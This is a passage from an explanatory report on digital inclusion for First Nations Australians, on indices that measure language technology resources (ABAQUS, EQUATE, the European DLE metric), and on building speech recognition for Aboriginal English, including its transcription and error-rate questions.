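This gives p ≈ 12%, as do the digital ability figures. Nearly nine in ten people are therefore in the English-only group, leaving aside the few who speak some other language at home. Most Indigenous people speak Aboriginal English, so if the researchers had counted it as a First Nations language, more than half the sample would be in the First Nations language group. Most speakers of Aboriginal English must therefore be in the English-only group.

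The index therefore cannot show whether speakers of Aboriginal English do worse than speakers of mainstream English. It puts a woman whose bank's voice menu keeps failing to recognise her speech in the same category as someone whose speech the menu recognises perfectly. Some of the people behind the 9.4-point gap may face a language barrier, so it is also wrong to treat that figure as the gap that remains without one.

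The same arithmetic can't show which category Kriol speakers are in, because there are too few of them to shift the averages much. Their classification may depend on whether the respondent or the interviewer thinks of Kriol as a language of its own.

The questionnaire does not appear to cover whether services work in people's languages either. The project's description lists internet access, costs, skills, online activities, barriers to use and demographics. The First Nations version adds the languages people speak, public phones and Wi-Fi, and news and media. Researchers already ask whether people have used online banking or government services, and could follow each of these questions with "Could you do it in the language you know best?" This question would help to separate a person's skills from the shortcomings of the service, and would also work for Aboriginal English.

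### Has the gap narrowed?

First Nations people's total scores in the 2023 and 2025 indexes, 65.9 and 63.4, are not comparable. The drop mostly reflects a new way of measuring affordability, which lowered that score from 89.0 to 57.3. The 2023 total is also inconsistent with the Productivity Commission's description of the three parts as equally weighted, since their plain average would be 71.2. The access and ability scores are more useful for comparing the two years.

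| | 2023 index | 2025 index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, First Nations people | 64.0 | 64.3 | +0.3 |
| Access, all Australians | 72.0 | 76.8 | +4.8 |
| Ability, First Nations people | 60.7 | 68.6 | +7.9 |
| Ability, all Australians | 64.9 | 73.6 | +8.7 |
| Ability, First Nations people in very remote communities | 45.8 | 54.5 | +8.7 |

Very remote communities were 19.1 points behind the national average for digital ability in both 2023 and 2025, because their score and the national score both rose by 8.7 points. RMIT University's *First Nations Australians twice as likely to be digitally excluded* presents the rise in the last row as good news, and people in those communities did report better skills. Daily internet use also rose in the communities that the Mapping the Digital Gap team visited, from 44% in 2022 to 62% in 2024. However, First Nations people fell further behind in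 access.

The 2023 figures for First Nations people as a whole are uncertain because they relied on 495 people from ten remote communities and very few from cities. The Commission advises caution with them. The figures for very remote communities are more reliable because the researchers returned to many of the same places, but neither set of figures suggests that the gap is closing.

### Target 17

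In 2021 all Australian governments committed to equal digital inclusion for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people by 2026. This is Target 17 of Closing the Gap, a national agreement on reducing Indigenous disadvantage. The governments then needed a way to measure digital inclusion.

The first measure was home internet access, which stood at 73.5% in 2014–15, according to the Productivity Commission's *Socio-economic outcome area 17* (2022). There was no matching figure for other Australians, so nobody could measure the gap between the two groups. In March 2025 the Commission switched to the share of people aged 15 and over who had used the internet in the past three months, which was 88.3% in 2022–23. This measure has no matching figure either, and it sets a very low threshold, since someone who watched one video in three months counts the same as someone who does all her banking online.

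The index has figures for both groups, and in 2024 the government committed $6 million to expand its First Nations sample. Thomas and colleagues describe the index as an indicator of progress on Target 17, but officially it is only a supporting indicator, which the Commission calls a "driver".

The Productivity Commission's *Closing the Gap Annual Data Compilation Report July 2026* (2026) therefore lists Target 17 as one of four targets whose progress it cannot assess. Another is Target 16, which concerns the strength of First Nations languages. The Productivity Commission's *Dashboard* (2026) still showed the July assessments in late November. On the index, the two groups were plainly unequal in 2024, with scores 10.5 points apart.

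The result for 2026 itself will come after the deadline. The Social Research Centre's *The Australian Internet Usage Survey* (2026), a brochure for this year's respondents, reports that invitations went to 10,849 addresses, and the researchers plan to publish the next index in 2027. A new Mapping the Digital Gap report is due in December 2026.

A $68 million package funded the extra surveys and also pays for free community Wi-Fi, a support line and digital mentors in remote communities. None of these measures is mainly about language, but a local mentor could give people practical help in their first languages, which Thomas and colleagues recommend. According to the Department of Infrastructure, the Wi-Fi now works in 23 communities, and the government plans to connect up to 53 more by mid-2027. The first attempt to award grants for the support line and the mentors failed in 2025. Applications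 for a second round closed on 30 June 2026, six months before the end of the target year.

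## Measuring languages: indices of digital resources and readiness

Whereas Australia's index scores people, researchers in language technology more often score languages, by counting the datasets, software and reference works that exist for each one. Kornai's four classes were an early example. Because these counts don't require interviews, they can cover thousands of languages that surveys are unlikely to reach.

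### What "low-resource" means

Researchers who don't use an index usually just call a language "low-resource". In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) looked at how researchers use this label in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing. Of its 80,314 papers, 22,504 name a language in the title or abstract, and about a fifth of those call a language low-resource or something similar. The label covers 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. An AI model sorted the titles and abstracts, so the figures may be slightly off, but the range is too wide for small errors to matter.

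Researchers describe both Basque and Hawrami, a Kurdish variety with almost no software support, as "low-resource". Some use the term for languages that linguists have barely described, and others for languages whose descriptions exist only as scans a program can't read, or whose speakers lack political recognition. One rough convention applies it to every language outside the hundred or so that the big web crawls and Google Translate cover. Because the term is used so loosely, a funder could spend all its money for "low-resource languages" on Basque and none on languages like Hawrami. The computational linguist Steven Bird objects to defining languages by what they lack and prefers "local languages".

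### Six classes

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes instead of just high-resource and low-resource. The classes are based on two counts for each language. The first is the number of labelled datasets in the catalogues of two large distributors. In these datasets, people have added the answers a program should learn, such as transcripts for recordings. The second is the number of Wikipedia pages, which serves as a proxy for the unlabelled text that models can also learn from.

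| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Navajo, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Irish, Zulu |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

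Joshi and colleagues count each dataset as one, whatever its size, because nobody can sensibly add hours of speech to pairs of translated sentences. But this means twenty minutes of recordings count as much as a thousand hours. Their classes also do not reflect whether anyone has turned the data into software that people can use.

For class 0, they thought catching up would take a huge and "probably impossible" effort. That may be true of machine translation in Warlpiri, but Aboriginal communities in Alice Springs designed games and bird guides that needed no datasets and no Wikipedia. A language could have a dozen such apps and still be in class 0.

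Mbengue (2026), in *In Data or Invisible*, reviewed work from 2020 to 2025 and named the scheme as the only quantitative approach, overlooking at least two others. The scheme is still in use, and Mbengue is extending it to databases of linked facts such as Wikidata.

### Speakers or languages?

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured how well the technology performs instead of how much data exists. For each task, such as translation or answering questions, they collected published test results. They divided each language's result by the best possible one, or by the best that any language had reached, to get a "utility" between 0 and 1. Then they weighted the utilities by demand:

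demand for a language = speakers^τ ÷ sum of speakers^τ over all languages

global score = sum of (demand × utility) over all languages

Choosing the exponent τ means deciding how much the number of speakers should matter. Demand is proportional to the number of speakers when τ is 1 and the same for every language when τ is 0.

In a hypothetical world with two languages, one has 90 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, and the other has 10 million speakers and a utility of 0.1. The same software gets a global score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 with τ at 1, 0.70 with τ at 0.5, and 0.50 with τ at 0.

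The choice of τ also changes which language a funder should help next. Weighting languages by their number of speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have good tools, because even a small improvement reaches so many people. Weighting them equally puts small languages such as Warlpiri and North Sámi first. A weighting between the two favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Data cannot settle which weighting to use, because the choice depends on whether the aim is to serve people or to keep languages in use.

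Language technology scored much better on most tasks when Blasi and colleagues weighted languages by number of speakers than when they weighted all languages equally. Published results for speech synthesis, which turns text into speech, covered more than 630 languages, but for most of them the quality was about half that of English. Tests of question answering existed for at most 17 languages. The wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not receive more citations.

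Utility is still calculated from test scores, and Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that real usefulness doesn't rise in proportion to them. For example, a translated medicine label that gets half the words right may be worse than no translation.

### Europe's metric

Software also depends on schools, laws and money. In *Digital Language Equality*, Gaspari, Grützner-Zahn and colleagues (2023) tried to account for both technology and context with a metric that gives each of 89 European languages, 54 of them regional or minority languages, a technological score and a separate contextual score. Their goal is for all languages to have the support and the context "to continue to exist and to prosper as living languages".

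The technological score comes from the European Language Grid, an online catalogue of more than 13,000 datasets and tools. Every entry earns points for its features. A collection of financial texts in one language might earn these:

- 5 for being a text collection
- 1 for having annotations, and 0.75 for having three kinds of them
- 2.5 for covering a single language
- 1 for being text, and 0.3 for covering one subject area
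- 3.5 for a licence that allows research

That gives the entry a score of 14.05, and a language's score is the sum of the scores of all its entries. In early 2023 English had by far the highest score. German and Spanish had about half its score, and Polish, Dutch and Swedish had about a sixth.

A dataset's size and quality don't affect its points, so one with two hundred sentences can earn as much as one with two hundred million. Gaspari and colleagues decided against a minimum size because small languages tend to have small datasets, which developers can merge. That's a fair reason, but a team that published one dataset in five parts would earn its language roughly five times the points.

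Researchers listed 72 possible factors for the contextual score, from economic size to podcasts, and found data for 46. They showed five versions of the score to language experts, and those who replied preferred one with only 12 factors. For each factor, the language with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. The score averages these values and then adjusts for the number of speakers and official status.

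Some of the experts thought that Irish and the other Celtic languages scored too high. Most of the data described countries rather than languages, so Ireland's strong economy and heavy investment in AI raised the score for Irish, even though most of that investment was in English. Gaspari and colleagues responded by adding penalties for declining languages and for national languages that compete with English. The penalties help in cases an expert has noticed, but experts gave feedback on only 56 of the 89 languages.

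Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, point out that giving a community AI tools improves only the technological side, and that some communities don't want outside companies to turn their language data into a commodity. Under a metric that gives more points for freer licences, as the European one does, such a community would score lower for keeping control of its recordings.

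### ABAQUS: six kinds of resource

ABAQUS, from 2026, scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100. Massoud and Ahmadi count six kinds of resource and give each a weight.

| Dimension | What they count | Weight | Count that earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Multilingual models that list the language | 6 | 11 |
| Corpora | Large text collections that include it | 5 | 9 |
| Benchmarks | Multilingual tests that include it | 5 | 9 |
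| Parallel data | Sentences with translations | 4 | See below |
| Grammars | Published grammars | 2 | 30 |
| Dictionaries | Published dictionaries | 2 | 20 |

The weights add up to 24, and the composite score is:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × level) ÷ 24

level = ln(1 + count) ÷ ln(1 + full-marks count), up to a maximum of 1

Parallel data has its own score out of 100, which is divided by 100 to get the level. A fifth of the score depends on how many of nine parallel collections include the language, two-fifths on how many other languages it is paired with, and two-fifths on the number of sentences.

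Because of the logarithm, the first item in each dimension is worth the most. Suppose linguists have documented a language thoroughly, with 30 grammars and 20 dictionaries, but it has nothing else. Both levels are 1, and the score is 100 × (2 + 2) ÷ 24 = 16.7. Then one of the nine corpora takes in some text in the language, and one of the eleven models adds it to its list:

corpora: 5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 10 = 1.51

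models: 6 × ln 2 ÷ ln 12 = 1.67

score: 100 × (4 + 1.51 + 1.67) ÷ 24 = 29.9

The score has almost doubled, but nobody has checked whether the model can produce one correct sentence. Massoud and Ahmadi openly describe the index as a measure of how well a language *could* be served, and they count claims about a model only as claims. The index includes benchmarks because a claim can't be verified without a test that covers it.

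Corpora and models also overlap heavily, since developers train models on the same web crawls. The same web pages can therefore earn a language points twice. A single system can also change the scores of hundreds of languages. For 499 of the languages, the only one of the eleven models that lists them is the translation system Omnilingual MT, and 452 of these have no other digital resource. Without it, those 452 would have only the points from their grammars and dictionaries, if they had any.

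Even with such generous scoring, 73.6% of the languages score below 10, including 3,609 that score zero. Only 2.4% score above 50. More than a third have at least one grammar, but only 210 (2.6%) appear in any of the nine benchmarks. So for most of the languages listed for a model, the index contains no evidence that the model works.

The scores also show large differences between languages that the older classes group together. Among the languages that both schemes cover, those in Joshi's class 0 have scores from 0 to 60. Nearly half of them now have at least one digital resource, while 12% have nothing at all.

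### Does the score predict performance?

Massoud and Ahmadi compared the index with how well actual systems perform. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. They also recalculated the weights for each task to give the composite the best chance of matching performance.

| Task | Composite | Best single dimension | Number of speakers |
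|---|---|---|---|
| Translating to and from English | 0.37 | 0.49 (corpora) | 0.41 |
| Finding a sentence's translation | 0.24 | 0.47 (benchmarks) | 0.35 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.20 | 0.36 (benchmarks) | 0.09 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.65 | 0.69 (parallel data) | 0.27 |

On every task, a single dimension predicts performance better than the composite score does. For judging whether translation is likely to work in a language, its corpora are a better guide than its total score. Massoud and Ahmadi accept this and recommend the composite only for comparing languages in general. They also write that it consistently outperforms simple measures such as the number of speakers, but in their own figures it fails to do so on two of the four tasks.

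The 0.49 correlation is a little inflated because one of the corpora was used to train one of the translation systems tested. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.33. The first three tasks also used Bible verses, so a system that does well on them could still fail on a text such as a tenancy agreement.

The overall result depends little on the choice of weights. When Massoud and Ahmadi randomly changed each weight by up to half, the share of languages scoring below 10 stayed between about 68% and 76%. Individual ranks were much less stable. A typical language with a score between 0 and 10 moved within a range of about 500 places, so a rank of 2,300th rather than 2,600th is weak evidence for a language campaigner to use.

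### EQUATE: readiness

The other index from 2026, EQUATE, covers 6,003 languages and asks where conditions would allow people to develop language AI. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, combine 29 features in three groups:

- AI resources, such as web text, Wikipedia articles, existing models, Bible translations, keyboards and archived recordings.
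- Social and economic conditions, such as official status, income, literacy and the distance to the nearest university.
- Digital infrastructure, such as household phones and computers, internet use and connection speed.

Experts set the weights by ranking the features in two surveys. Occhini and colleagues report recruiting 30 people from each of two fields, though their lists of respondents come to 28 and 20. Specialists in multilingual technology ranked the ten AI resources. Text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, came first, Wikipedia second and audio last. That order suits languages with plenty of writing, but for a mainly oral variety, recordings may be the most useful resource available.

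The other survey went to researchers who study how people use and adopt technology. They ranked phones first on the infrastructure list and a language's institutional status first on the social and economic list. Occhini and colleagues chose respondents based on their publications, conferences and employers. Some respondents probably speak minoritised languages, but the surveys didn't set out to recruit speakers.

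Each feature becomes a number between 0.01 and 1, and a weighted geometric mean turns each group into one score. The final formula is:

readiness = (resources × society × infrastructure)^(1/3) × penalties

A penalty applies when a yes-or-no feature, such as a national cybersecurity law, is missing. A weak group lowers the geometric mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Good internet therefore can't make up for a near-total lack of data, which seems right.

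The data behind the social and infrastructure scores are a bigger problem, because they mostly describe regions or whole countries. Where a region has no figure, Occhini and colleagues use the average of the country's other regions or, failing that, the figure for a country at a similar level of development. A Warlpiri speaker is therefore assigned the income and internet access of people who live hundreds of kilometres away. First Nations people in very remote areas score far below their neighbours on Australia's index, so even accurate regional figures would make their communities look better connected than they are. The same kind of error raised Irish's score in the European metric.

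### Who gets the models

Occhini and colleagues also counted the models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets. They ranked languages by their number of models and fitted a power law:

models for the language at rank k = C ÷ k^α

A larger α means a steeper drop. α is 0.89 down to about rank 116 and 1.69 after that. The number of models therefore falls by 46% from rank 50 to rank 100, and by 69% from rank 200 to rank 400. Nearly all the languages above the break are official languages of states or international bodies. Occhini and colleagues interpret the break as the line between languages with institutional support and those without it. That is plausible, though official languages also tend to have more speakers and more funding.

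They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same number of models and 1 if a single language has them all. It was 0.910, and it rose to 0.966 when they left out multilingual models. Many of the models available for small languages are therefore multilingual ones that cover a long list of languages.

Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explain only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. On the fitted line, a language with twice as many speakers has about 24% more models. Nigerian Pidgin, with some 85 million speakers by Occhini and colleagues' count, has 10. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers. European minority languages often do well, which the researchers attribute to EU support. Wealth alone doesn't have that effect, since only 6.8% of Australia's languages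 have any model, compared with 14.7% of Nigeria's.

Occhini and colleagues stress that a model on Hugging Face is evidence of effort but not of quality. The website also lacks closed systems such as ChatGPT, which far more people use, so a count of ten models for Nigerian Pidgin doesn't measure how well the leading chatbots handle the language.

The paper's claim that the gap is widening exponentially also calls for some caution. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four. But the absolute gap would grow even if both grew at the same rate. The stronger evidence is that English has moved further above the level the power law predicts for it.

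The most practical result is a list of 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that look ready for language technologies but have fewer than three models or other tools. CHIA, the Cambridge research centre whose director runs the project, expects funders and policymakers to use the index to decide where AI could do most good. Occhini and colleagues warn that readiness doesn't show demand. A high score means that tools are feasible, but only the speakers can say whether they want them.

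### From resources to people

A language's score on any of these indices can rise without its speakers finding it easier to fill in a form. Even Blasi's utility, the closest to real use, measures how well a system performs on a test. Misra, Zamir and colleagues looked at users instead in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*. After adjusting for economic and demographic differences between countries in a regression, they found that the share of people who use AI was about 20% lower than predicted where low-resource languages prevail. For example, if a country's economic and demographic conditions predicted that 10% of people would use AI, the actual figure would be about 8%.

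This is decent evidence that language holds back AI adoption. But a national figure can't show whether the people who don't use AI are the ones who speak the minoritised language, or whether AI benefits those who do use it.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by linking the two kinds of index. When a major system adds a language, that language's ABAQUS score jumps at once. Researchers could survey its speakers before and after the change, using questions like those in the Australian index, and do the same in a neighbouring community whose language was not added. If online banking or clinic bookings rose only in the first community, that would suggest the support behind the higher score had helped its speakers.

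### Sharing a code, or having none

Anyone who counts resources by language first has to decide what a language is. Most researchers follow ISO 639-3, an international standard that gives each language a three-letter code. Massoud and Ahmadi use the codes to match their sources, and every entry in EQUATE has one.

ABAQUS attributes about 250 million speakers to Malay, a figure that covers a range of closely related varieties, including Indonesian. Yet Malay ("zlm") scores only 24.12, while Indonesian ("ind") ranks 11th in the world. Developers label most of the data and models for these varieties as Indonesian. Malay therefore looks like a very large, neglected language, but much of its shortage comes from this labelling.

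Software adds to the confusion. *GlotLID* (2023) describes a widely used language identification program that labels Alemannic German, the German of Switzerland and nearby regions, as "als", which is the ISO 639-3 code for Tosk Albanian. If nobody notices the error, a web page in Alemannic German can be counted as an Albanian resource.

Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, call varieties without a code "effectively invisible" to language technology, because nobody can track what exists for them or how well systems perform. Bavarian has a code, so it appears in the big catalogues, but the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, are grouped into broader categories even though they are the everyday speech of about 300,000 people. A code doesn't guarantee support, however, and many Kurdish varieties that have one still lack it.

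Some dataset makers improvise labels for varieties that have no standard code. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) found twelve such varieties in one collection, labelled as if they were forms of Javanese when they were dialects from elsewhere. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) is more careful. Its team generally treats anything with an ISO 639-3 code as a language, but admits that speakers may disagree. For some varieties of Romansh, in Switzerland, the team added finer codes from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages and dialects. For Ladin, in northern Italy, it adopted names that speakers support.

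Researchers can also measure differences between speakers who share a language code, as long as the test data record who is speaking. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering was about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. Platzgummer and colleagues want rules requiring developers to report such "dialect gaps".

The contact varieties Nigerian Pidgin and Kriol have language codes, so an index can show how few digital resources they have, but Aboriginal English has no code. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) notes the same problem for other non-standard varieties of English. Because Aboriginal English has no code, anything developers make for it counts towards English, just as most of its speakers fall into the "English only" group in Australia's index. Occhini and colleagues consider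 English "overresourced" and argue that another English model adds little. By that reasoning, a speech recogniser that understood Aboriginal English would also add little, however useful it was to Aboriginal English speakers.

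## Speech recognition for Australian Aboriginal English

Google and the University of Western Australia are working on a speech recogniser for Aboriginal English. They signed a research agreement in November 2023 and announced the project in February 2025. The university collects recordings of Aboriginal English, and Google wants to use them to improve voice search, dictation, its voice assistant and YouTube captions.

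Most of the public information about the project comes from the people running it, including Ben Hutchinson of Google and Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, who are linguists at the university. Collard belongs to the Nyungar people of southwest Western Australia, and Aboriginal English is her first language.

### From "light" to "heavy"

Aboriginal English developed through forced contact. Governments took Aboriginal children from their families, made pupils speak English and forbade them to speak their own languages. Around 80% of First Nations people in Australia now speak Aboriginal English, also called "home talk", and for many children it is their first and only language.

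Besides saying "aks" for "ask", speakers often drop an "h" or add one, and pronounce "-ing" as "-in". The grammar allows double negatives ("never done nothing") and double subjects ("My niece, she did it"). Some of the vocabulary, such as the Nyungar word "dardy" (good or good-looking), comes from ancestral languages. Speakers may also end a sentence with "unna" or "inni", which work roughly like "isn't it?"

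Linguists disagree about whether Australian Aboriginal English is one variety or several. It ranges from "light" forms close to standard Australian English to "heavy" forms close to Kriol, which speakers of standard English mostly cannot understand. An ordinary English recogniser might therefore transcribe one Aboriginal English speaker fairly well and produce nonsense for another, and an average error rate would hide the difference.

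Because Aboriginal English uses mostly English words, outsiders often mistake its different rules for errors. Hutchinson and colleagues describe discrimination against its speakers in schools and courts. They also quote a reader of an online article about Aboriginal English in health care, who asked in a comment whether it still served Aboriginal children to keep using "Pidgin English" when nearly all of them were taught in English.

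### Putting on a voice for the phone

*‘We gotta act white’* (Rodríguez Louro, 2025) reports on interviews, led by Indigenous researchers, in which people described putting on a "customer service voice" or a "professional white voice" to get a device to work, sometimes in their own kitchens. Amy, 25, asked her device to call one of her sisters, and it rang a former boss she no longer speaks to. Tina, 49, asked for "Bindi Bindi", a song by the Aboriginal artist Gina Williams whose title is Nyungar for butterfly, and couldn't get it to play.

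Some interviewees blamed themselves when speech recognition failed. One thought, "maybe it's because I have a low IQ". Earlier studies found that speakers of mainstream English tend to blame the software instead. Rodríguez Louro doesn't give the number of interviewees, so her article is good evidence that this harm occurs but not of how common it is.

In a larger American survey, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) questioned 215 speakers of minoritised varieties of English in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and along the Gulf Coast. The Tucson group, mostly Native American, is closest to the Australian case, but it had only 25 people.

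| | All 215 | Tucson group |
|---|---|---|
| Felt excluded on cultural, ethnic or racial grounds | 53.5% | 72% |
| Felt self-conscious about their speech | 27.4% | 44% |
| Repeated themselves when the system failed | 82.8% | 84% |
| Stopped using the technology when it failed | 49.8% | 80% |

All the participants said they regularly used voice technology, so many of those who "stopped" in the last row had probably just given up on a particular occasion. Anyone who had abandoned it for good would be missing from the sample. Liang and Wassink had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to their phones.

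Self-blame shows more clearly in the written and spoken answers. One Tucson participant described always wondering what they had done wrong, while recognising that "it's really not your fault". Someone in Atlanta reported feeling inadequate in their first language. Participants took the failures personally even though they understood that the developers had overlooked people like them, so an error message that says "Sorry, our mistake" may not help much.

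Switching voices also makes the problem harder for companies to detect. If a woman's ordinary request fails and the same request works in her "white voice", the recording of the successful attempt doesn't show the system how she normally speaks. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, note that the big companies train their recognisers partly on recordings from their customers. People who have given up on voice technology add no recordings to this training data.

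Markl and McNulty also argue that a dataset should be balanced between groups, because one that merely represents the population still leaves small groups with little data. In Australia the numbers support them. First Nations people make up 3.8% of the population, and about 80% of them speak Aboriginal English:

0.038 × 0.80 ≈ 0.03

A thousand hours of speech from a perfectly representative sample of Australians would include about 30 hours from Aboriginal English speakers. Those 30 hours would have to cover everything from light to heavy Aboriginal English, and the speakers might have switched to standard English for part of that time.

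### Who would gain from it

Hutchinson and colleagues think Indigenous people should be able to use language technology in whichever of their varieties they prefer. They want developers to take contact varieties as seriously as ancestral languages, because Indigenous cultures are still changing. Collard told the news agency AAP, as quoted in SBS's *Google and language researchers team up to teach AI Aboriginal English*, "I want to give my mob the choice, the option to use technology."

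One objection to building speech recognition for Aboriginal English is that most adult speakers are already good at switching to standard English. Some may even prefer to use standard English with a machine if it is faster. Hutchinson and colleagues raise this possibility and acknowledge that there is little research on what speakers need. A company could spend years developing dictation in Aboriginal English and then find that people were happy to dictate in standard English and wanted something else. The strength of the objection depends on what the speech recognition is used for.

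| Use | Whom the speaker is addressing | Who can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating a message | A device | The speaker, by reading it back |
| Voicemail transcripts | A friend or relative | The recipient, who knows the speaker |
| Video captions | Usually other people | Viewers, who may never have heard Aboriginal English |
| Voice assistants and automated call centres | A machine | Often nobody, because another program reads the transcript |

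Switching to standard English is a workaround only when people are talking to a machine. They shouldn't have to change how they speak when leaving a voicemail for a sister or yarning on a video so that software can transcribe them. The video's viewers may also be strangers who can't correct a bad caption even by listening closely. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) links errors in automatic subtitles to lower ratings of both the speaker and the content. Some listeners already think Aboriginal English is bad English, so faulty captions could do its speakers particular harm.

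Mistakes could do the most harm in call centres, since banks and government services use them. Recognising the words may not be enough, because many Indigenous people find direct questions awkward or offensive, and some answer "yes" to a non-Indigenous questioner without having fully understood, a habit linguists call gratuitous concurrence. An automated line that asks "You want to close your account, is that right?" could record a "yes" correctly and still get the caller's wishes wrong. It is unclear whether people respond to machines this way, so a bank should find out before relying on such answers. Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest that assistants should handle questions ending in a tag like "unna", which may be a more natural way for speakers to ask for information.

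There is now some evidence of demand for speech recognition that works for Aboriginal English. Rodríguez Louro's interviewees wanted devices to recognise Aboriginal accents and words like "dardy", and one described "feeling cool" when the technology worked. They also warned developers that not all Aboriginal people sound the same. An earlier interview study of language technology had pointed to practical benefits from better speech recognition. However, participants in the Getting in Touch workshop, most of whom worked with ancestral languages, asked for games and maps instead. Since only some people would welcome an Aboriginal English recogniser, there is reason to offer it as a choice.

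### Recording people at home

Rodríguez Louro and Collard had spent years recording "yarning", an Aboriginal form of storytelling and conversation, with no set questions. Yarning produces natural speech, but it had also brought out stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide. The linguists keep those recordings closed, and they decided that the method was unsuitable for recordings that would go to Google.

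For the new project, the researchers hired Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned company, to design pictures that would get people talking about everyday subjects such as fishing or going to the shops. Participants are paid and can record at home, which is more comfortable than visiting a university or corporate office. Recording at home should also improve the data, because people who feel ill at ease may switch to standard English. All the research assistants doing the fieldwork are First Nations people.

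The choice of speakers matters as much as the setting. *The Yarning Corpus*, an earlier collection from Perth, contains 517,600 words from 58 speakers born between 1931 and 2009, but all of the speech is of the light kind. A recogniser trained only on that collection could do well in a Perth office and fail in a remote community where people speak something closer to Kriol. The Google project therefore covers southwest Western Australia, the Pilbara in the state's north, Queensland and Alice Springs. Covering four regions doesn't guarantee enough heavy speech, because people within a region also differ, so the team would need to check how much of each kind it had collected.

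Indigenous research assistants led by Collard then screen the recordings and transcripts and delete anything culturally unsafe, such as stories about particular people and places. *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* (Hutchinson, 2025) describes a strict protocol that also covers dates. This protects people, but it could leave the recogniser fewer names and places to learn from, and people use these when they ask a phone to call a cousin or give directions. The team might have to make up for this with a separate list of names that communities are happy to share.

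### Writing down an oral variety

Aboriginal English has no agreed spelling, so someone also has to decide what counts as a correct transcript. Experts on Hutchinson and colleagues' team went through 776 public YouTube videos (111 hours, including 77 hours of unscripted speech). They counted a speaker as using Aboriginal English only if they heard at least two features that distinguish it from standard English. The team drafted transcription guidelines using examples from these videos and is still extending them with community members.

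Under the first version of the guidelines, transcribers write borrowed words from pidgin and ancestral languages as the speaker said them and add an English translation. They also keep tags like "unna". Ordinary transcribers might replace or drop both, and a recogniser trained on their work would learn to do the same. However, the guidelines are based on narrow evidence, and Hutchinson and colleagues don't claim that public videos represent how people talk or write in private messages.

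How much to standardise spelling and wording depends on who will read the result. "Noongar", "Nyoongar" and "Nyungar" are spellings of the same name, and a search engine that converts the first two to "Nyungar" can find more of the right pages. In a text message, the same conversion would replace the spelling the sender chose. If a woman dictates a message to her sister ending in "unna" and her phone writes "isn't it", her sister will understand the message, but it will no longer sound like the woman who sent it.

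Hutchinson and colleagues call this kind of damage "torque", a term from the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star for what happens when a classification system twists people's lives to fit its categories. Bowker and Star's examples include racial classification under apartheid. The comparison is easier to accept for a system that rewrites the speech of hundreds of thousands of people every day, always towards their colonisers' spelling, than for a single text message, where it sounds overblown.

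### Two errors in ten words

The word error rate has this problem built in, because it compares spellings. Take a sentence of ten words, in which Gadigal Country is the area around Sydney and "Blak" is a spelling that Indigenous people have deliberately adopted:

- Reference: That Blak artist from Gadigal Country is playing here tonight
- System A: That Black artist from Cadigal Country is playing here tonight
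- System B: That Blak artist from Gadigal Country is paying her tonight

Each system gets two of the ten words wrong, with none missing or added, so both have a word error rate of 20%. Anyone reading A's version would still know where to go tonight, but B's version mentions a payment instead of a concert.

Hutchinson and colleagues plan to build a list of spellings that the community commonly accepts and use it when they calculate the error rate. Before comparing the system's output with the reference transcript, a program would convert the accepted spellings of each word to a single form. "Cadigal" is an accepted spelling of "Gadigal", so it would no longer count as an error.

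| | No list | List accepts Gadigal/Cadigal | List also accepts Blak/Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| System B | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With the place name on the list, A scores better than B, as it should. The last column is more difficult. If "Blak" and "Black" count as the same word, a system that never writes "Blak" can get a perfect score, and its developers have no reason to fix it. But the two words sound alike, so counting them as different penalises the system for a distinction it can't detect from the audio. Only the context or the speaker can show which spelling is right, and some speakers will care much more than others. Letting users choose their preferred spelling in a settings menu would probably serve them better than any scoring rule.

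A list of accepted spellings can't settle disagreements between communities either. One that accepts "Nyungar", "Noongar" and "Nyoongar" scores the recogniser fairly, but a group may still want its own captions to use its own spelling. Adding entries to the list also lowers the error rate without improving the software, which can mislead anyone comparing systems. A company should therefore publish the list and report its score with and without it.

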